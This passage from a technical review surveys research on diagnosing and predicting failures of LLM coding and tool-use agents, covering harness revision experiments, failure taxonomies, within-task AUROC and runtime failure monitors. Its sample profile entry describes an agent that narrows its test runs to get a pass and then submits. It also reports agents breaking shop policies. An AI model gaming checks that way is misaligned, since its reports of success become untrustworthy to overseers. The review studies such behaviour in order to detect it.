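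Zhang and colleagues tested the system with three LLMs on 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 180 from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed with the initial and final harnesses, with two attempts per task.

| Benchmark | LLM | Held-in | Held-out | Held-out gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 21.4 |
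| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 14.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 14.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5 → 58.2 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 6.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1 → 42.5 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 21.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5 | 53.7 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 1.5 |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7 → 62.8 | 45.6 → 55.0 | 9.4 |
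| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 24.4 |
| AppWorld | GLM-5 | 47.8 → 92.2 | 41.1 → 77.8 | 36.7 |

All nine combinations improved on both sets. The average gain was 16.6 points on held-out tasks and 17.9 on held-in tasks, so the edits did more than fit the failures they were based on. Some gains were tiny, though. GLM-5 gained 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is one extra success in 66 attempts.

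The held-out gains are also somewhat inflated, because the held-out tasks help decide which edits are kept. An edit that does nothing has about an even chance of avoiding a loss on each set, so roughly one in four such edits will be kept because of lucky runs. An unbiased figure needs a third set of tasks that affects neither the proposals nor the choice between them. *ASPIRE* keeps its test data out of reach of the agent's files, tools and conversation. Luck can't explain the largest gains, such as GLM-5's on AppWorld.

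The starting harness was deliberately bare, with a short prompt, basic file tools and a shell. One of the edits for MiniMax M2.5 inserts an instruction after 50 tool messages telling the agent to stop repeating itself. Many mature harnesses probably already have this safeguard, so the same procedure might improve them much less.

A more basic limitation is that the system looks for patterns only in failed runs. If 80% of failed runs contain long stretches of exploration, we can't tell whether these are linked to failure without checking how many successful runs contain them too.

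### Comparing failures with successes

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) makes this comparison using a four-letter code for an agent's steps: X for exploring (reading files, searching), E for executing (writing files, running commands), P for planning and V for verifying. Rules assign X, E and V, and the LLM marks its own planning steps. A run that reads two files, changes one and tests it becomes X-X-E-V.

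Deng's main data are 347 runs from eight days of real use of DunCrew, an agent platform that runs on the user's own computer. Only 26 failed. The agent almost never checked its work straight away. Only 2.1% of E steps were followed directly by a V. All 20 runs that contained E-V succeeded, but at the overall success rate of 92.5%, 20 runs picked at random would all succeed 21% of the time. The correlation between verifying at all and succeeding was 0.09, which is not statistically significant.

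Deng found only one three-letter pattern that was significantly riskier, P-X-P, in which the agent plans, explores and plans again. Runs with this pattern failed 17% of the time, compared with 6% for runs without it. However, four letters allow 64 such patterns, and if none of them had an effect, testing all 64 at the 5% significance level would still produce about three significant results.

Deng then applied the code to 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent with Llama models, which had solved 338 of their tasks.

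| | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Edits followed directly by verification | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| Edits followed directly by another edit | 41.5% | 63.6% |
| Longest unbroken exploration, average steps | 4.8 | 11.0 |
| Four edits in a row, average count per run | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Four verifications in a row, average count per run | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average steps per run | 16.0 | 30.1 |

In solved runs, the agent went from editing to verifying about twice as often. (In the discussion, Deng gives the two rates as 28.1% and 13.5%, which conflicts with the table but has about the same ratio.)

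Part of this gap comes from the coding, because V for SWE-agent includes the command that submits the work, and successful runs are more likely to submit. Going by the averages, a solved run has about 6.7 edits and an unsolved one about 11.9. If these runs submitted as often as the SWE-agent runs that Cho and colleagues studied, and always straight after an edit, leaving submissions out would lower the two rates to roughly 40% and 23%. Testing would still be linked to success, but less strongly. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that records with the same structure need not have the same meaning.

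Some patterns are specific to one system. Deng found that long series of edits and long series of tests were signs of failure only in SWE-agent. DunCrew has a separate component that checks edits, which may be why runs with three E steps in a row succeeded 96% of the time there. P-X-P cannot occur in SWE-agent because that agent must issue a command every turn and so never has a pure planning step. The evidence on long exploration is mixed. Deng counts it among the findings that replicated, but DunCrew runs with three explorations in a row succeeded 94.4% of the time, slightly more often than average.

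Unsolved SWE-agent runs are also almost twice as long as solved ones, which gives every pattern more chances to occur. Four edits in a row are still about three times as common per step in unsolved runs. But the two groups contain different tasks, and a harder task could cause both the extra editing and the failure.

### Pairing runs of the same task

Suppose, for example, that an agent fails 70% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones. It explores at length in 60% of hard runs and 10% of easy runs, but exploring has no effect on the outcome. In 100 hard runs and 100 easy runs, 61% of the runs with long exploration will fail, against 28% of the others. A profile based on these runs would wrongly list long exploration as a serious weakness.

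Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task prevents this mistake. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) does this with a system called RiseHarness, which repeats every task and picks out the "flipping" ones, which have both successful and failed runs with the same LLM and harness. The successful runs show that the agent can do the task and serve as a comparison for the failed ones.

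RiseHarness compares each pair of runs and turns the differences into a statement of what the harness should do under some observable condition. It then checks the statement against a second log, which records the harness's internal function calls, because the agent's own log can be misleading. For example, an agent that seems to ignore an error message may never have received it because the harness cut the output short. Or the harness may already provide the feedback that a proposed fix would add, in which case the problem is how the LLM responds to it. Finally, RiseHarness groups statements that a single change could address and ranks the groups by how many different tasks they cover.

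Wang and colleagues applied this to two LLMs on 100 difficult terminal tasks, with four runs per task in the final evaluation.

| LLM | Harness | Success per attempt | Tasks solved all four times | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | Original | 50.3% | 39% | 59% |
| GPT-6-sol | Revised | 55.5% | 46% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Original | 56.8% | 37% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Revised | 64.0% | 51% | 73% |

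Most of the gain is in reliability, as one would expect from a method that studies tasks the agent can already solve. These are also the tasks on which RiseHarness developed its changes. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which it did not use for that purpose, the final DeepSeek harness gained 3.1 points per attempt. (Wang and colleagues also report a gain of 7.3 points there, but it belongs to an earlier version that they picked because it did best on that benchmark.)

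The internal records seem to matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues left out both these records and a handbook that links the harness's behaviour to its code, DeepSeek's success rate on the development tasks was 7 points lower, barely above the original harness's rate. Many of the diagnoses made from the agent's logs alone were presumably wrong or useless, although this test covers only one LLM.

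Pairing doesn't work for tasks that the agent never solves, which made up 41% of the total for GPT-6-sol. Also, two long runs differ in hundreds of ways, most of which don't affect the outcome. To find out whether a suspicious step caused the failure, a modeller has to change that step and run the agent again. *Dittany* (2026) describes a system called DoVer that tests explanations of failures this way. For example, a modeller could restart a failed run 20 times from just before the suspicious step and another 20 times with the step corrected. If 4 of the uncorrected runs and 14 of the corrected ones succeed, the step made failure more likely.

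### Fixed lists of failure types

A modeller can also sort failures into categories drawn up in advance, rather than deriving them from the agent's own runs. The best-known list is probably MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Its 14 failure modes cover poor specification and system design, poor coordination between agents, and errors in checking work or deciding when to stop. The modes came from a close analysis of 150 run logs and were then used to label more than 1,600. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to agents that handle IT incidents.

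*Model or Harness* proposes a longer list of 41 failure modes, organised by where the fix belongs. It assigns each mode to a link between two components, such as the LLM and its tools, and to the side of the link that is at fault. Vaughan (2026) attributes the scheme to Raj and colleagues in *Model or Harness?*, an article for users of the coding agent Codex. The article says the scheme is appealing because MAST and similar lists classify what went wrong, which often leaves developers guessing where to fix it.

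The best of four LLM judges agreed with human category labels for the 41-mode scheme at a kappa of 0.76. The two people who labelled failures for Shi and colleagues agreed with each other less, but the categories and runs were different, so this doesn't prove that the 41-mode scheme is easier to apply.

Agreement also doesn't make a label correct. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026), by an engineer at the software company Funnel, describes an agent that repeated one database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one case, the tool returned only a 20-row preview, and the LLM, GLM-5.2, was trying to get the remaining rows. Two careful people reading such a log would probably still both blame the LLM. Claude Opus 4.8 coped with most problems of this sort, so the LLM and the tool both contributed, and a scheme that blames only one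 will omit the other's contribution.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) collects 255 such cases from four agent products and frameworks. Each bug depends on both something the LLM does and how the harness handles it. In one example, a subagent received a copy of the lead agent's history, mistook it for its own instructions and launched another subagent. *When Agents Fail* (2026) argues that assigning blame requires evidence from the runs as well as a grid of LLMs and harnesses. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) observes that even when the harness is clearly at fault, the log seldom shows which line of code or prompt is faulty.

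A fixed list is still better for comparing agents, because its categories stay the same from one agent to the next, but those categories are usually too broad for prediction. For example, the "step loop" category in Bi and colleagues' scheme would cover both Funnel's repeated queries and SWE-agent's repeated tests, which arise in different conditions and need different fixes.

Patterns derived from an agent's own logs can be more specific, but they are also more likely to be flukes. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own harness and in a neutral one and found no clear difference over 80 tasks. Arjmandi then split the tasks by type and found that Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points worse on repository tasks and 23.7 points better on contest problems, with a p-value of 0.003. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and says the result needs a new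 experiment designed to test it. Nearly every pattern found by searching logs needs one too, because it was also chosen after seeing the data.

### When a fix works

A harness change aimed at one weakness may raise the success rate for another reason, so an improvement does not prove that the diagnosis was right.

Extra attempts can make a revised harness look more effective than it is, but they can't account for the gains in *Self-Harness*, which are averages over single attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AHE, a system that diagnoses failures from logs and revises the harness, with three LLMs on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When AHE was given test results as feedback, its revised harnesses raised the average success rate per attempt only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The success rate with AHE rises to 79.0% if a task counts as solved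 when any of five attempts solved it, but five attempts in the original harness, with the tests used to pick out a successful one, gave 82.0%.

The change may instead have affected the scoring. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several articles, and its usual score counts only exact matches. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, found that "Marcy Playground was formed first." counted as wrong because the expected answer was just the band's name. Suppose a developer diagnoses weak reasoning and adds a reasoning step that also shortens the answers. The score would rise even if the reasoning stayed the same.

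Kim and colleagues mainly asked whether better harnesses let agents solve new tasks (expansion) or the same tasks more often (elicitation). They measured pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If an agent's chance of solving each task rises from 20% to 60% per attempt, pass@1 rises by 40 points but pass@64 hardly changes, because it was already close to 100%.

On LawBench, where the LLM predicts the charges in criminal cases, an optimised harness raised pass@1 for GPT-OSS-20B by 25.1 points. With the original harness, the LLM solved 53 of the 100 test cases at least once in 64 attempts. With the new harness, it solved 49 of these and 7 others, so pass@64 rose by only 3 points. The 49 cases solved with both harnesses account for 21.0 of the 25.1 points. Such a gain can come from fixing a specific weakness or from clearer instructions that make every step slightly more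 reliable.

Improvements were especially limited on hard tasks. When Kim and colleagues optimised a harness for Qwen3-8B with extra weight on hard HotpotQA questions, pass@1 on these questions rose to 59.3%, from 56.9% with their earlier optimised harness. The share of these questions solved at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%, while the larger Qwen3-32B reached 78.0% with the original harness. Patterns shared by the failed runs on the remaining questions may be symptoms of the LLM's limits. An agent that can't find a bug will often repeat similar edits and tests, and preventing the repetition won't help it find the bug.

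The study also includes a case where the diagnosis looks right. To find out who produced the film *Blow Out*, the agent needed an article about George Litto. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and missed the article in all 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the article in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122. This is much stronger evidence than a higher score alone, because the step blamed for the failures changed and correct answers followed.

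Deng's study shows how statistics on a fix can mislead. Deng added to DunCrew a program called Governor, which warns the agent when it detects a risky pattern. The success rate rose from 88.1% to 94.3% after the change, and runs with a warning succeeded 96.4% of the time. But many of Governor's rules can apply only after several steps, and DunCrew's failures tended to come early, so runs that lasted long enough to trigger a rule would probably have succeeded without it. Even a rule that Deng switched off because it rested on a false assumption has a 100% success rate over 43 runs. Deng acknowledges that only a randomised test could settle whether Governor works.

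Conversely, a correct diagnosis may not measurably improve results. In an experiment in *Agent System Operations* (2026), a program found the exact step that caused the failure in all 72 faulty runs, but giving the agent this information repaired only two more runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50).

Several checks help show whether a fix worked for the expected reason. In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) verify that the new part of the harness was triggered, since otherwise it can't have helped. The gains should also be concentrated in runs where the condition targeted by the fix occurred. If a rule about failed edits helps just as much in runs without any, it is helping for some other reason. Any interruption might break a loop, so a useful control is to interrupt the agent at the same point with a message that contains no advice.

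### An entry that could turn out wrong

All this suggests that a profile entry should include a prediction, written before anyone tries the fix. AHE sets a precedent by linking each harness change to a predicted outcome, according to *RobustSGPO* (2026). The sample below uses invented numbers for a coding agent like the one in the parse_date log, which got a passing result by running fewer tests.

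| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | One LLM version in one harness version; 10 repository tasks, repeated until 80 runs met the condition |
| Condition | The full test suite has failed at least twice, and the agent has not reopened the source code since |
| Behaviour | The agent runs fewer tests, gets a pass and submits |
| Frequency | 24 of the 80 runs, or 30% (95% interval 21–41%) |
| Outcome | 20 of these 24 runs failed, against 28 of the other 56 |
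| Same-task difference | Failure is 25 points more likely with the behaviour (95% interval 5–45) |
| Rival explanation | The agent narrows its tests when it cannot fix the bug |
| Prediction | If the harness runs the full suite before each submission and shows the agent the result, the behaviour will fall from 30% to about 10% of runs that meet the condition, and failures in those runs will fall from 60% to about 55% |

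The raw difference in failure rates is 33 points, but the entry's prediction uses the smaller same-task difference, which isn't affected by how hard the tasks are. If the behaviour adds 25 points to the risk of failure, cutting it from 30% to 10% of runs should prevent failure in about 5% of all runs. The frequency interval treats the runs as independent, but they come from only ten tasks, so the true uncertainty about new tasks is larger.

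Testing whether failures drop takes far more runs than testing whether the behaviour does. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop in the behaviour at the usual 5% significance level, the modeller needs about 60 runs that meet the condition in each version of the harness. Detecting the drop in failures takes about 1,500 such runs per version. With only 60, a developer can find out whether the fix changed what the agent does, but not whether it prevented failures. If the larger test shows that the behaviour has become as rare as predicted but the failure rate is still 60%, the behaviour was probably a symptom of bugs that the agent could not fix. If failures fall while the behaviour continues, the change helped for some other reason and the entry is still unconfirmed.

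## Testing whether a behavioural model predicts failures

Calling an agent's failures predictable can mean four things: that a task will probably fail, that the run in progress is failing, that a run went wrong at a particular step, or that a run is failing in a particular way. Each claim needs its own test, because a model can pass one test and fail the others.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| This task will probably fail | Make the forecast before the run starts, on tasks kept out of the fitting |
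| This run is failing | Repeat each task with the same agent, and check whether failed runs score higher than successful ones at a fixed turn |
| The run went wrong here | Compare with steps that people have marked as faulty, or correct the step and rerun from there |
| The run is failing in this way | Compare with labels from people who have not seen the forecast, or check the log against a written rule |

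### Ranking, calibration, lead time and false alarms

AUROC measures only how well the scores rank failed runs above successful ones, with ties counting as half. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the scores are usable as probabilities.

A model is calibrated if its forecasts match observed failure rates, so that about 30% of the runs to which it gives a 30% risk fail. But a model can be calibrated by giving every run the average failure rate, which doesn't help identify the runs most likely to fail. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for success), depends on both calibration and how well the model ranks runs by risk. Lower scores are better. For the invented agent that failed 30 of 100 runs, a constant forecast of 30% scores 0.21. The model that considers whether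 the agent tested its work, and forecasts a risk of either 13% or 55%, scores 0.17.

Lead time is the time between the alarm and the end of the run. An alarm at the last step may be correct, but it comes too late to act on.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what a success is worth. If a success is worth v, finishing the run costs s and the risk of failure is p, then continuing is worth (1 − p)·v − s. The developer should therefore stop the run only if

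p > 1 − s/v

If a success is worth ten times the cost of finishing the run, stopping early is worthwhile only when the risk of failure exceeds 90%. Later in the run, when finishing costs a fifth as much, the risk has to exceed 98%. These thresholds leave out anything else the saved money could buy. The rule also requires calibrated risk estimates, and AUROC doesn't measure calibration.

### A score that knows only the task

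Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each. Task A fails in 9 of 10 runs and task B in 1 of 10. A predictor that never looks at a run gives every run of A a risk of 0.9 and every run of B a risk of 0.1. With ten failed runs and ten successful ones, there are 100 pairs to compare:

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 81 | right |
| A | A | 9 | tie |
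| B | B | 9 | tie |
| B | A | 1 | wrong |

The pooled AUROC, which uses all 100 pairs, is (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.90. The within-task AUROC uses only the 18 pairs in which both runs come from the same task. All 18 are ties, so this AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

The example comes from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, where tasks A and B are real bug reports from the web framework Django. Its authors, EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, split the pooled figure into two parts:

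A(pooled) = w·A(within) + (1 − w)·A(cross)

Here w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and the same LLM, and A(cross) is the AUROC over all other pairs. In the example w is 18%, but with 100 tasks like A and 100 like B it would be 0.18%. In the four main sets of public logs that EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues analysed, w is at most 0.07%. Pooled AUROC therefore barely measures whether a predictor can distinguish a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

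Real predictors can also do well without seeing a run. Ge and colleagues' formula includes task difficulty, which they can estimate from the task's text, code repository, reference solution and tests, using embeddings and an LLM's ratings of the task. On held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the formula's predictions reach an AUROC of 0.841, while published figures for monitors that read the run are often 0.85 to 0.94. The comparison slightly favours the formula, because the difficulty estimate uses a reference solution, which doesn't exist for a bug that is still open. With the problem statement alone, the formula's AUROC is 0.786.

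### Repeated runs of the same task

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues separated difficult tasks from failing runs by using logs in which the same agent had attempted the same task several times. They trained predictors on the first few turns of each run, using message lengths, error words, repetition, the variety of tools and the text itself. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. They compared these predictors with a "difficulty oracle", which uses only the failure rate of the same LLM's other attempts at the task.

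| Logs | Runs | LLMs | Oracle, pooled | Predictor, pooled | Predictor, within-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3 | 0.945 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.52–0.65 |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 1 | 0.974 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 17 | 0.894 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |

The oracle easily beats the predictors on pooled AUROC, but its within-task AUROC is 0.5 by construction, and it needs earlier attempts at the same task. For new tasks, a predictor based on the issue text and the repository's name had a pooled AUROC of only about 0.6 on the two coding sets. Within-task AUROC can use only tasks with both successes and failures, which made up 22% to 28% of the LLM–task pairs in the three sets.

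Published monitors did no better early in the run. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the state-machine classifier of Cho and colleagues and matched its published AUROC on complete SWE-agent runs (0.806 against 0.799), but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. They also tested EarlyEval, a released system for stopping runs early, on SWE-rebench. Its pooled AUROC was up to 0.72 before the agent had acted, but its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 after five steps and stayed below 0.58 even on finished runs.

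The rebuilt classifier also scored higher with a cut-off that a live monitor couldn't apply. Its AUROC was 0.630 when it read the first 25% of each run, but 0.566 when it read up to a fixed turn that showed it about as much of the log. The 25% cut-off reveals the run's final length, which is enough on its own for an AUROC of 0.614. Tests should therefore use fixed turns, such as the fifth or the tenth.

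### When a failing run starts to look different

Evidence about the run itself accumulates as the run proceeds. Among 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 at the first turn to 0.598 at the tenth. Without this restriction, short runs would drop out and the later figures would describe a different group.

Failures of weaker LLMs were easier to detect. In the SWE-agent logs, the within-task AUROC at turn ten was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Across the 17 LLMs in LiveClawBench, it was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The LiveClawBench figures for individual LLMs are noisy because the benchmark has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or around 60 per LLM. But if the trend is real, monitors tested on old or small LLMs will look better than they would on current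 ones.

Evidence of a coming failure may exist inside the LLM before it appears in the log. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that simple classifiers applied to an LLM's internal activations predict failure from the first round of interaction. Stopping the runs that the classifiers predicted would fail cut generated tokens by 60% on the crafting game TextCraft and 55% on the shopping benchmark WebShop. The target was to let at least 90% of the runs that would have succeeded continue.

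EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues tried similar classifiers on two LLMs that had each attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times. The average within-task AUROCs were 0.509 and 0.513, and for one of the LLMs the data rule out an average above about 0.55. The activations did contain information about the repository and the length of the log, both of which are clues to the task. These results don't refute the token savings on TextCraft and WebShop, which were measured with different tasks and LLMs. But those savings could come from abandoning hard tasks. If so, a forecast made before the run would save even more tokens.

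### Whether to stop a run

A developer with a fixed token budget can use predictions to choose which tasks to attempt or which runs to abandon. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues compared these uses by replaying recorded runs. For each policy, they repeatedly used it to pick a task, drew one of that task's recorded runs at random, and deducted the run's tokens from the budget. The aim was to solve as many different tasks as possible.

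With a budget of two million tokens, the LLM Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 53 tasks when it worked through them in order. It solved 167 when the tasks were ranked by another LLM's success rate divided by the number of tokens each task used, close to the 173 solved by a policy that knew the true success rates. The token counts came from complete recordings, which a developer wouldn't have in advance, and some of the gain may come from choosing tasks that use few tokens. The ranking also helps only those who can choose their tasks, not a company that has to fix one urgent bug.

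Using the rebuilt state-machine classifier to decide which runs to stop after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than ranking, depending on the budget, and no more than working through the tasks in order. Adding this monitor to the ranking made no measurable difference. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues also simulated better monitors. Stopping runs began to help only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of two to ten million, presumably because a small budget is best spent on easy tasks that seldom fail. These thresholds apply to a decision at turn five in replayed logs, and may be lower in other settings.

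Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, had more success by waiting longer. Their monitor, FailFast, is an LLM with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps, and it flags nothing during the first 20 steps. They trained it on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, and on a measure of progress that they obtained by replaying the agent's commands and counting how many of the required tests its unfinished code passed.

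FailFast used an alarm threshold chosen to stop about 5% of the runs that would otherwise succeed. It saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of all tokens across four LLMs, although it was trained on only one of them, Qwen3.6-27B. For that LLM, a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%, so FailFast detects more than run length. But Qwen3.6-27B solves 66.6% of tasks, and losing 5% of those successes to false alarms would lower its success rate by about 3.3 percentage points.

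Restarting stopped runs can recover the loss. With a looser threshold that stops about 25% of successful runs, restarting from scratch gave a success rate of 66.8%, almost the same as never stopping. The rate rose to 71.8% when the new run could inspect the old run's code changes and choose whether to apply them, so most of the gain came from reusing unfinished work rather than from the alarms themselves.

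Agents can also forecast their own failures. In *BAGEN* (2026), a rule that stopped a run once the LLM judged the task impossible cut the tokens used on failed runs by 28% to 64% and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had the largest reduction in tokens but also the highest rate of false aborts, 6.6%.

### PrefixGuard's warnings from partial logs

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues) asks a narrower question at each step, which is whether the run will end in failure within the next H steps. With H = 3, only the last four steps of a failed run count as positive examples. With H unlimited, every step of a failed run does. The system works as follows:

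1. An LLM proposes, once, how to split the log format into fields such as tool, arguments, result and status. It plays no part in the live scoring.
2. The system converts each step's text into word frequencies, and a small network sorts the step into one of 16 or 32 event categories. The network learns categories that help predict failure, so they need not match any tool or action.
3. A recurrent network reads the events in order and updates the risk after each one.
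4. An alarm sounds when the risk crosses a threshold set on successful runs kept out of training.

Huang and colleagues set the threshold using the highest risk reached in each of those successful runs. With 99 runs, the threshold would lie just above the 90th-lowest of these peaks. If future successful runs resemble these, each has at most a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm.

In the table, AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of steps that are positive. Lead is the average share of a failed run that remains after the alarm, counting missed failures as zero.

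| Benchmark | Horizon H | AUPRC (guessing) | Failures caught | False alarms | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 | 0.84 (0.30) | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| WebArena | unlimited | 0.95 (0.80) | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| tau2-bench | 3 | 0.70 (0.09) | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| tau2-bench | unlimited | 0.86 (0.43) | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 3 | 0.59 (0.09) | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| SkillsBench | unlimited | 0.97 (0.77) | 70% | 10% | 56% |
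| Terminal-Bench | 3 | 0.56 (0.07) | 96% | 10% | 22% |
| Terminal-Bench | unlimited | 0.96 (0.76) | 88% | 11% | 62% |

PrefixGuard had a higher AUPRC than every baseline in all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. On average, it beat the best baseline, a recurrent network that sees only tool names and statuses, by 12 to 22 points, depending on the benchmark. The share of failures caught means little without the lead time. A simple anomaly detector caught every failure on three of the benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left. PrefixGuard's short-horizon alarms on WebArena also come late. Runs there average nine steps, so a lead of 4% is less than one step.

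The main doubt is that every task in the test set also occurs in the training set, and Terminal-Bench has nearly 390 runs of each task. A network that reads the text of each step could learn to recognise the task and predict failure from how often agents fail it. With an unlimited horizon, this could account for much of the score. Huang et al. and EsfandyariDoulabi et al. both used 10,832 runs from tau2-bench, presumably the same ones. On that benchmark, predicting failure from an agent's failure rate on its other attempts at the same task gave a median AUROC of 0.855. The problem is smaller at short horizons, because the monitor also has to predict when the run will end. Huang et al. acknowledge that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

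### Models of normal behaviour

Control engineers often detect faults without any examples of failure. They fit a model to normal operation, run it alongside the system and watch the residuals. For example, the system y(t) = 0.5·y(t−1) + 2·u(t−1) has a steady output of 4 when the input is held at 1. If a worn valve halves the effect of the input, the next output is 3 instead of the predicted 4, and the one after is 2.5 instead of 3.5. The residual stays at −1 even after the output settles at its new level. A weakened input would produce this constant residual because the input is held constant.

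For an agent, the residual can be how improbable each step is under a model fitted to ordinary runs. This residual measures departures from the agent's usual behaviour, so it detects failures only to the extent that the agent fails by doing something unusual. An unusual step may also be a clever one, and an agent that habitually skips its tests will have a low residual when it skips them again.

Training the model only on successful runs should help, because it is then less likely to treat habits that lead to failure as normal. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a system called OAT, which finds the faulty steps in runs already known to have failed. OAT needs only one model, whereas Wilson and Akrout's hallucination detector compares the residuals of two.

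OAT represents each step by a vector h_t, taken from the internal activations of an LLM and reduced to 64 numbers. It joins the vectors into a smooth path X and passes them through a neural controlled differential equation:

z(u) = z(0) + ∫ f(v, z(v)) dX(v), with the integral running from 0 to u

The state z summarises the run so far, and the small network f determines how far each movement along the path shifts it. A linear map turns z back into an expected vector ĥ_t. Training on successful runs makes ĥ_t match h_t as closely as possible. In a failed run, a step's anomaly score is the squared distance between ĥ_t and h_t. OAT flags steps that score higher than 80% of the steps in held-out successful runs.

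Yeh and colleagues trained OAT on about 80 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for tool use. They tested it on 88 failed runs from MCP-Atlas and 184 from Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs. AUROC here is the probability that a faulty step scores higher than a sound one.

| Method | MCP-Atlas F1 | MCP-Atlas AUROC | Who&When F1 | Who&When AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at random | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
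| GPT-5, shown the log | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Isolation forest | 0.41 | 0.59 | – | – |
| OAT | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

OAT does better than GPT-5 and takes about a second per run, even when it has to compute the activations, compared with roughly 40 seconds for GPT-5. But on MCP-Atlas, the isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector that scores each step separately, does nearly as well as OAT. This suggests that most of the benefit there comes from learning what normal steps look like, and little from modelling how one step leads to the next. On Who&When, fewer than one in five flagged steps is the marked one.

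OAT also can't serve as an early warning in its present form. It fits the path through all the steps and rescales time by the final length, so it needs the finished run. Its threshold would flag about four steps in an ordinary successful 20-step run. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues tested a released live monitor that learns only from normal runs. On SWE-rebench, its within-task AUROC reached 0.55 to 0.57, and only late in the run.

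### Explicit models against simpler predictors

On prediction alone, explicit models don't beat black boxes. For PrefixGuard, Huang and colleagues built both a recurrent network and a state machine from the same event categories, merging histories with similar failure risks to form the machine's states. The machines have 5 to 32 states on average, depending on the setting, and reach 91% of the network's AUPRC. The network loses 0.4 to 2.4 points by using event categories instead of the full word frequencies. Memory of the order of events also adds little, since the recurrent network was better than a network without it on two benchmarks and worse on the other two, with differences of at most 2.4 points.

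Simple baselines are hard to beat when tasks are pooled. On one LLM's SWE-bench runs, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues found that the length of the log so far predicted failure better than the best classifier on the LLM's activations, at every turn they checked. Within a task, however, length did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), so early on it appears mainly to indicate which task the agent is doing. A new model should have to beat length both across pooled tasks and within tasks.

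A state machine can also be combined with written rules. Huang and colleagues used the rule that an agent must read something between any two changes it makes. At one state of a tau2-bench machine, the average risk of failure within three steps was 14%. The risk was 10% for runs that had obeyed the rule and 31% for runs that had broken it. Adding the rule raised the machine's AUPRC from 0.457 to 0.510.

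Rules can also identify how a run goes wrong. Huang and colleagues checked 359 retail runs against five rules from the shop's policies, such as cancelling only pending orders, and confirmed each violation in the original log. They found violations in 19 of the 94 failed runs and 21 of the 265 successful ones. The rules therefore explain only some of the failures, but they also detect policy violations that the success rate doesn't show.

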